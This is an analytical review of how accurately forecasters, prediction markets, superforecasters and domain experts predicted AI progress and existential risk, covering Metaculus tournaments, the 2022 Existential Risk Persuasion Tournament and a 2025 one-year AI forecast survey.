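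Another 16 questions asked for a number. Eight results came out on the faster side of the forecast and eight on the slower side, so there was no bias, but only two fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, which means the distributions were far too narrow. Dillon also looked at 41 questions that asked when something would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early. Because early events resolve first, these seven could overstate how often AI beat expectations, so he also checked the questions still open. For five questions, the crowd had given at least a 75% chance that the event would have happened by then, and it had happened for two.

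Dillon's and Prieto's findings conflict less than they first appear to, because a crowd can expect too many milestones and too little benchmark progress at the same time. Milestones can be missed for mundane reasons. Dillon found cases where apparently nobody had attempted the task, or where a team had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, as the question required. A top benchmark score, by contrast, rises whenever a single group publishes a better result. The yes/no questions in Dillon's sample also had short lead times, with a median of 77 days and all under a year.

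### How accurate the forecasts were

The weighted forecast's average log score in Prieto's sample was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast scores 0. A reply under Prieto's post explained that, with a base-2 logarithm, the score measures bits of information beyond the flat forecast. On that basis, the crowd typically assigned the correct answer about 1.6 times the probability density that a flat forecast would on AI questions, and 4.5 times on all numerical questions. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance, despite the prize money.

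A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair. Many of the tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which was unusual for the site. A forecast that can't be changed in the year before a question resolves should score worse than one that people can revise until the last week. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. The early closing probably explains part of the difference, though nobody seems to have recalculated the site-wide average for questions that closed similarly early.

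The employee also questioned another of Prieto's figures, that about 70% of the forecasts had beaten the flat one. Even a perfect forecast of the total of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because the totals 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are less likely than they are in a flat forecast, so 70% isn't by itself a sign of poor forecasting.

The average depends heavily on a few questions. On four of the benchmark questions, the crowd had put a tall spike of probability on or next to the final value, and each scored between 5.3 and 6.8. Two of them were about the same video game, Montezuma's Revenge, and resolved at the bottom of the permitted range, which Prieto called "slightly fake". The other 28 benchmark questions averaged 0.04, about what a forecaster who knew only the permitted range would score. The two questions about graphics-chip prices pulled the average down, with scores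 of −8.07 and −5.67.

Prieto found no correlation between the score and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100. He suspected that once there are 25 forecasters, adding more makes little difference.

### Why the result on lead time is weak

Prieto found no change in accuracy as lead time grew. This would matter a great deal for long-range forecasts if it held generally, but his data can't show that it does.

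The resolved questions fall into three groups by the time between closing and resolution. The 26 with gaps of four to ten months averaged 0.82, the 20 with gaps of ten months to just over a year averaged 0.51, and the 23 with gaps of about two years averaged 0.73. These averages show no trend, but one or two questions can change each of them a lot. Without the graphics-chip question, the four-to-ten-month average would be about 1.18, and accuracy would seem to fall with time.

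Prieto's regression estimated the change in log score per day of lead time, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002. A loss of 0.002 a day adds up to 0.73 over a year, which is more than the average score. The data are therefore compatible with forecasts losing all their value within a year or improving at the same rate.

The baseline may also have changed. If question writers allowed wider ranges for later dates, which would be reasonable, forecasters could make larger errors and still get the same score.

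Above all, the resolved questions did not test longer lead times. The tournament included questions more than six years out, but the longest gap among the 69 resolved ones was about two years. The remaining 42 included those for which accuracy earned no prize. Some of these 42 must have come due since Prieto last updated his work in June 2023, but there seems to be no published update.

Prieto also scored a smaller set of AI questions that Metaculus had run on a separate part of its site in late 2019 and early 2020. The participants were top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. By 2023, 34 questions had resolved, and the average log score on the 11 numerical ones was 1.766, far above 0.701. He found no bias towards fast or slow progress. On the 23 yes/no questions, the forecasts seemed underconfident, if anything. His estimate implies that when the group said 70%, the right forecast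 would have been about 85%, but the uncertainty was large enough that the group may have been well calibrated.

The higher score may not be due to the invited participants, because the questions were different and there were only 11 of them, so a single bad miss could lower the score by 8 points.

### Were the forecasts "near chance"?

In March 2023, a post on the EA Forum pointed out that Metaculus' crowd median had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, compared with 0.126 across all questions and 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The post described the crowd's performance in that category as "close to random". The criticism mattered because people were citing the site's forecast dates for AGI. One commenter on the forum post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* dismissed those dates as no more reliable than chance, and another asked what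 "chance" would mean for a question about a year.

Metaculus replied with an analysis of every resolved question in its AI categories, 64 yes/no and 88 numerical. Lower is better for every score in the table.

| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

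Metaculus argued that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions, and that even 0.207 was much better than guessing. It suspected that AI questions are harder than most. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would expect to score worse than 0.207 on events whose probability was between about 29% and 71%. Metaculus then simulated outcomes assuming that the crowd's average probability for each question was exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

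The simulation counters the claim that the crowd was badly calibrated, but the crowd may still have known very little, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Its score of 0.207 on AI questions means its squared error was only 17% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. Across all subjects, its squared error was about half that of the constant forecast.

Grilo (2023) found in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* that the crowd median scored 0.210 on AI questions. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 54% to everything that happened and 46% to everything that didn't. He thought that replacing 50% with a number like that would rarely change a decision. The crowd still did better than a simple rule that used only the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved "yes", which scored 0.248 on AI questions.

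Grilo's score for the weighted forecast was 0.160, considerably better than the crowd median's 0.207. Metaculus' own figure was 0.182, the same as Grilo's for forecasts made a tenth of the way through each question's life, so the two may have scored forecasts from different times. Either figure weakens the argument that AI questions are simply hard. The weighted forecast drew on the same users and questions as the median, so a better score than 0.207 was possible.

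Metaculus' public track record that spring is weak evidence of how lead time affects accuracy on AI questions. Only 13 of the 46 questions in the "artificial intelligence" category had been open for a year, so the scores at different lead times come from different sets of questions. The median's Brier score was 0.198 at resolution, 0.240 six months earlier and 0.254 a year earlier, and the year-ahead score was no better than that of a constant 50% forecast. The weighted forecast scored better a year ahead (0.107) than at resolution (0.128).

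Metaculus was right that "near chance" is a poor description of its AI record as a whole, but the description did fit the crowd median on yes/no questions well before they resolved, which is the forecast most visitors would have seen. Forecasts on numerical questions were better. Their continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, was 44% below the baseline, although a flat baseline can be easy to beat. On these questions the weighted forecast did slightly worse than the plain median. Metaculus explained that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and that pushing its forecasts further in the same direction increased the errors.

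Metaculus published its analysis on 30 May 2023, and no later study seems to have scored its AI questions as a group. The figures therefore mostly describe forecasts from before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and the crowd may have changed since. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress, but he expected forecasters to have learned from this, as he had. In response, Metaculus opened a question on whether its crowd would keep underestimating benchmark progress. It is unclear how that question turned out.

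### Prediction markets

Traders now bet on AI in several large prediction markets, which could in principle fill the gap since 2023. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold mostly uses play money. No published study appears to score the AI markets on Polymarket or Kalshi separately. Researchers question how accurate prediction markets are on scientific subjects, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*.

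The closest figures for prediction markets cover science, technology and health together. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares Hypermind's markets with those of its larger rivals, using scores from the independent website Brier.fyi. In this combined category, Polymarket's average Brier score was 0.103 and Kalshi's was 0.192, based on roughly 28 and 37 markets, only some of which can have been about AI. The scores use prices from halfway through each market's life, which could be a few days or many months before the answer was known. They aren't comparable with Metaculus' 0.207 because the questions and lead times differ.

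A market's overall calibration is even less informative about AI. Servan-Schreiber reports that Kalshi's prices differed from actual frequencies by an average of 1.6 percentage points across 347,373 markets. But 88% of those markets were priced between 45% and 50% at their midpoint, and most of these were short, repeating contracts designed to be close to coin flips. By some estimates, sport makes up 75–90% of Kalshi's trading volume. Good calibration on such contracts is almost no evidence that a price of 30% on an AI milestone next year is reliable.

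*Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, which uses data from April 2026, reports an average Brier score of 0.025 across all subjects one day before resolution. That is an excellent score, but by then the answer to many questions is nearly public. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares the average price of "yes" on Manifold with how often "yes" turned out to be right. Prices were too high by about 8 percentage points early in a market's life, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point near the end. Dillon found the same tendency to expect too many events on Metaculus, although the Manifold figures cover all subjects, not just AI. Heavier trading on Manifold didn't make prices more accurate.

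In *Calibration City*, wasabipesto, the developer of Brier.fyi, matched 931 markets from different sites about the same events, so that no site would gain from having easier questions. Metaculus did best on scientific topics. Ryan Kidd, one of the project's donors, had urged wasabipesto to track forecasts about AI capabilities and AI companies in particular. wasabipesto planned to feature them, but the project's final report gives no score for AI. Kidd also worried that short markets that had already closed might be a poor guide to the AI questions he cared about most, which had long lead times. wasabipesto agreed that past performance might not carry over to those questions.

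## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Testing Kidd's worry requires people who have answered both near-term and long-range questions. The main study of such people is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats would kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also forecast dozens of smaller developments over about the next three years, such as benchmark scores and the price of hydrogen.

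The organisers knew that the method suited the subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and near-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). Other researchers have relied on the forecasts anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats them as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though it adds that they aren't necessarily correct.

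### Participants, stages and incentives

About half of the participants were superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes one of the institute's later projects, defines superforecasters as people who came in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on GJ Open. The other participants were experts on AI, biological risks, climate, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

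Sources disagree about whether the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, from the institute's own series on the tournament, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it has probably swapped the numbers. A reader's comment below it attributes the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk to 88 people, which is impossible if there were only 80 of them. The difference is too small to matter for the results.

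The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to believe in an AI catastrophe.

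The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined groups argued and forecast again. A final round of revisions ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science* mentions 59. The smaller figure is probably the number of topics, since many topics had forecasts for several dates. The risk of extinction from AI, for example, was one topic with separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

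Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped others forecast better. For forecasts about dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, because the real outcomes would come too late to use.

The arguments changed few minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to bring knowledge, for superforecasters to bring skill at prediction, and for the two groups to converge. They disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 almost as much at the end as at the beginning. Some participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for any of a dozen mostly anonymous teammates to reply. Another thought that, with 59 topics to cover, participants discussed each too little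 to find the source of any disagreement.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As support, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This pattern is also consistent with a sincere belief that AI will be safe until it becomes much more capable.

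### The risk estimates for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Any fall in the world population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The table gives each group's median forecast.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
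| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between experts and superforecasters, measured in percentage points, was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. The ratios were similar, with the experts' estimate of extinction about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high numbers for one risk also tended to give high numbers for the others, so part of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general.

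Forecasts like these vary widely around the median. The superforecasters' median chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. One superforecaster began the tournament at 21.9%, according to an institute employee's reply to a comment on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. At least one entered zero, which is hard to defend as a probability for anything logically possible.

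Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered the median answer by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters.

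### The AI forecasts that came due

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* singles out four AI results. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth was AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

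| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts' median year for the medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

The 9.3% for MATH is best read as the probability that superforecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A benchmark score can take so many values that the chance of any exact one is close to zero, and participants answered such questions with five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The olympiad figures are the probabilities that participants gave to an AI winning gold by the time one did.

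For the benchmarks, the ideal figure is about 50%, not 100%. If a result lands exactly on a forecaster's median, the probability of doing at least that well is 50%, and a well-calibrated forecaster's figures will average about that over many questions. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was close to ideal. Their forecasts for MATH and MMLU were low, but the results were only at about the 79th and 75th percentiles of what they expected. For the superforecasters, the MATH result was at the 91st percentile and the MMLU result at the 93rd, both still inside a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

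Only the olympiad result fell outside that interval, and only for the superforecasters. That result is also subject to the bias towards early "yes" answers, because the institute couldn't have scored the question yet if no AI had won gold by mid-2025. The superforecasters' 2.3% was still a poor forecast, but it shouldn't count as a random draw from their AI forecasts.

Without the medal question, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. If both groups had been well calibrated and the three remaining questions were independent, the chance of an average that low would be 0.8% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts. The chance that the three probabilities add up to s or less is s³/6 when s is no greater than 1, and the totals here are 0.366 and 0.899. But the three scores aren't independent, and if they rose and fell in perfect step, the chances would be 12%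 and 30%. The true chances are somewhere in between, so bad luck could plausibly explain the experts' errors, while the superforecasters probably expected too little progress.

Other AI forecasts from the tournament proved wrong even earlier. Superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million and experts predicted $65 million, while outside estimates for GPT-4, released in March 2023, were around $60 million. Forecasts of how much computing power a dollar would buy were also wrong soon after the tournament ended, and one estimate was already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, as Steinhardt also provisionally found in 2023, but both comparisons include MATH and MMLU, so they are only partly independent.

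### How the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations of participants' accuracy, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the middle is at about the 57th percentile.

Only four of the 38 questions were about AI, so beating the superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each would have raised the experts' overall average by only about 0.05 standard deviations. Both groups also did badly on some of the same questions. The superforecasters gave the olympiad medal a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. The experts' forecast was better, but both scores are close to the worst possible score of 1.

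The experts' forecasts on climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did on both these questions and the AI ones, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was fast.

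The comparison used each expert's forecasts within their own field, so the experts on hydrogen were different people from the experts on AI. A tie between superforecasters and "domain experts" is therefore an average over several professions. The four AI results suggest that AI specialists were more accurate than superforecasters, so the tie does not show that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

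Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Luck alone can't explain this gap.

Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the experts and the superforecasters would have. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants were, which would put it near the 84th percentile. That gain is more than five times the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

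### Losing to simple rules

Individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change formula, though the evidence for that is weak, and there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is very hard to beat on such questions. If a nuclear attack has a 1% chance in a given period, a rule that always answers 0% will usually score slightly better than a forecaster who correctly says 1%. The rule loses its advantage the first time an attack happens, but two or three years without one won't reveal the mistake.

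The comparison is a poor guide to forecasts of AI because it averages over 38 questions, most of them not about AI benchmarks, and so doesn't show which rule would have been more accurate on AI alone. Predicting "no change" is a weak rule for benchmarks, and extending the trend can overshoot, as it did for MATH in 2023.

This result weakens the case for relying on superforecasters' estimates for 2100, which rests partly on their record of beating other methods. Here they beat the public but lost to a straight-line extrapolation on hydrogen prices and benchmark scores. Extrapolation can't usefully estimate the risk of human extinction, though, so the result doesn't provide a better estimate to replace theirs.

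### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. If the most accurate participants had agreed on how dangerous AI was, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the median risk estimates of each quarter. It also correlated accuracy with participants' estimates of several risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant.

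These are fewer separate results than they seem, because people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the rest. And 38 questions, many of them related, measure individual skill only roughly. Suppose that skill explains 5% of the differences between people's scores on one question, and luck explains the rest. Over m independent questions, skill's share of the differences in average scores is

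R = 0.05m / (1 + 0.05(m − 1))

and the correlation that researchers observe is the true one multiplied by √R. With 38 independent questions, R is 0.67, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.24. If the 38 are worth only eight independent questions, R falls to 0.30 and the same correlation would appear as 0.16. With 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The 5% and the eight are illustrations, but they show that a moderate link between skill and beliefs about risk could have gone unnoticed. A very strong one probably couldn't.

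The participants' similar backgrounds make it harder to find a link between accuracy and views of the future. The superforecasters had already passed a test of accuracy, and the experts had publications or relevant jobs. Apart from the public sample, the study left out the sort of people who forecast badly. A correlation is usually weaker within a group selected for high ability than in the whole population, so the result is weak evidence on whether good forecasters in general see the future differently from bad ones. It is more informative for policymakers, who usually have to choose between two sets of well-qualified people.

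Mixing subjects may also have cancelled out a real pattern, since skill at forecasting carbon capture has no obvious bearing on whether someone can judge if AI will kill everyone. On the AI questions, the experts gave more probability to what happened and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, which is some reason to take their worries more seriously. But this compares two groups on only four related results, and the groups differ in many other ways, including their links to effective altruism. A better test would be to check whether, within each group, the people who were most accurate about AI were more worried than the rest, though with so few AI questions resolved, the accuracy scores would be very noisy.

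Another problem is that people who disagreed about 2100 often agreed on the near-term questions. The institute had chosen some of these questions as early warnings, but the participants most and least concerned about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. In a post written with the institute about its plans for further research, Morris acknowledges that if two camps expect the same results in 2030, the results can't show which camp is right about 2100.

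Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, an outcome favours one view over another by the ratio of the probabilities that the two views gave it. If both camps gave an outcome 60%, the ratio is 1 and nobody has a reason to change sides. The olympiad medal was more informative because the experts had given it 8.6%, which is 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should afterwards have given the experts' view a probability of about 79%. That is a sizeable shift, but the medal is evidence only about the speed of AI progress in mathematics.

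Most of the disagreement about extinction seems to be about what AGI would do and whether people could stop it, rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts who answered put it at 2%. When the organisers asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 1% and the experts raised theirs to 6%. This reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates from about nine to six. Scores on MATH or MMLU cannot settle the remaining disagreement. Only about 20 experts answered these questions, so the ratios are rough.

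Forecasts from Samotsvety, another group that earned its reputation on short-range questions, are a further reason to doubt that accurate forecasters agree about the risk. Thirteen of its forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same date at 2.13%. The definitions differ, since a takeover needn't kill anyone, but that probably doesn't explain a twelvefold gap.

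The near-zero correlation also doesn't show whether anyone's estimate is right. Even if accurate forecasters had agreed that the risk was 0.1%, they might all have been making the same mistake. But the correlation does mean that nobody can use the scores from this tournament to argue that the superforecasters' 0.38% is more credible than the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

### Questions due in 2030

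The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. That makes them medium-range questions. The main ones about AI and its effects are:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%
- whether a publicly known "advanced AI" will have appeared, on a definition of the tournament's own
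- how much the United States will spend on computer research and development
- what share of people in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, will be working or looking for work
- what share of US economic output will come from software and information services
- whether AI will have caused a catastrophe or human extinction, to which superforecasters gave 0.01% and 0.0001%

The Bostrom question can provide strong evidence only if he affirms that AGI exists, which would favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The extinction question can only be scored as a "no", because nobody would be alive to score a "yes". The economic indicators will have clear answers, but a recession or an ageing workforce could affect them more than AI does. They also usually move slowly, so a forecast of "no change" may again be hard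 to beat.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who were accurate on the near-term questions are also accurate on the 2030 questions, and whether the best medium-range forecasters hold different views about existential risk. The first comparison will be a more direct test than the 2025 correlation because it uses two sets of scored forecasts, rather than scores and beliefs that nobody can check. The institute also intends to repeat the exercise with the 2050 questions. Until 2050, the longest lead time it can score will be about eight years, compared with 78 years for the forecasts of extinction by 2100.

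## One-year forecasts of AI progress in 2025

The persuasion tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030, but a later survey asked for forecasts only a year ahead, and that year has passed. AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked what would be true by 31 December 2025, so the forecasts were made 11 to 13 months ahead (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Five questions were about benchmark scores, four about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were, one about revenue and one about public concern.

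### Who answered

After filtering the data, the organisers had answers from 421 people. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and some probably followed well-known AI researchers who had shared their own forecasts. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, later analysed the results with the organisers and found that 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it.

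Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey defined HLMI as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch considers this combination of views fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

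The survey's respondents aren't typical of AI experts at large. The survey didn't use a random sample, and researchers who think AI is overhyped were unlikely to hear of it or take it. The results show how well a group that expects very fast progress could forecast one year of it. The group's errors are most informative where it underestimated progress, because most other people would probably have expected even less.

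### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

The table's starting values are those respondents saw when the survey opened. A RE-Bench score of 0 is the performance of the code that a model starts with, and 1 is that of a strong human solution. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result. Intervals were optional, and only 111 to 149 people gave a valid one for each question.

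| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
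| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were far better than Hypermind's in 2021. The intervals were also reasonable, since on average across the seven questions, about 77% of them contained the result.

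The FrontierMath forecast was among the best in the table partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. According to Epoch, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined forecast of 40% fell between the two. If the survey had closed the day before the announcement, FrontierMath would have been its worst benchmark forecast.

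Epoch read the few dozen explanations that respondents left for their Cybench forecasts. Some stressed how hard the tasks were but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies wouldn't publish high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. Binksmith and colleagues had also given respondents an outdated record of 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. With ten points added, the median forecast would still have been ten points too low.

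The forecast for annualised revenue was about half the actual figure. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so for a growing company it is higher than the total for the year. Some respondents may have forecast the total by mistake. Of the 33 who explained their answers, only two clearly did so, and nine referred to annualised revenue.

An outdated starting value explains more of the error. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch later put OpenAI and Anthropic together at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year, and xAI reportedly added about $0.1 billion, for a total of $6.5 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the updated starting value and closed about 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because respondents underestimated growth, which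 was actually a factor of about 4.7. They did so even though, as Epoch points out, they were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Every month the polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and around 0.6% named computers or technology, compared with a forecast of 2%. A few forecasters predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses or safety worries to push AI up the list. Epoch suspects that many others picked a round number, in which case the error is weak evidence of how well they understood public opinion. Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated concern, so the results don't support any simple claim that benchmark gains translate into practical effects faster or slower than expected.

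### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, originally rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. Survey respondents forecast whether the rating in each area would rise above that of o1-preview, a model from September 2024.

| Risk area | Rise | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
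| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts on the three questions that resolved have a Brier score of (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²)/3, or about 0.26 (own arithmetic, from the published medians). This is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

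Three questions are far too few to conclude that the forecasters did no better than guessing. If OpenAI's models had stayed below the high threshold for weapons, the score would have been 0.12, which would have looked excellent. Even if all three probabilities had been exactly right, the score could have fallen anywhere from 0.12 to 0.42 by chance. The answers also weren't independent, because one company decided all of them by assessing its own models.

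OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the following month Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the weapons question would resolve as ambiguous because the new version tracked that risk differently. The final results count it as a "yes". According to Epoch, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. If the organisers had left the question unscored, as they earlier planned, the Brier score on the other two questions would have been 0.14.

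A model could meet the definition of "high" either by helping to invent a truly new threat or by giving enough help to someone with basic training. Many respondents doubted that a model could do the first, which was a reasonable argument for their 30% forecast, and Epoch thinks they were right. But they hadn't expected models to do the second. Epoch notes that superforecasters and biologists made a similar mistake in a separate study.

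### Early and late dates for HLMI

People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the earlier group's accuracy score averaged −0.014 and the later group's averaged +0.059, where higher is better. This gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

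This weakens an inference in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The post says that because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for HLMI in 2030. But someone who expected HLMI in 2045 and forecast the same benchmarks equally well could make the same argument for 2045. As in the persuasion tournament, people with similar near-term forecasts can have very different long-range ones. Epoch gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey and had a median date for AGI of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

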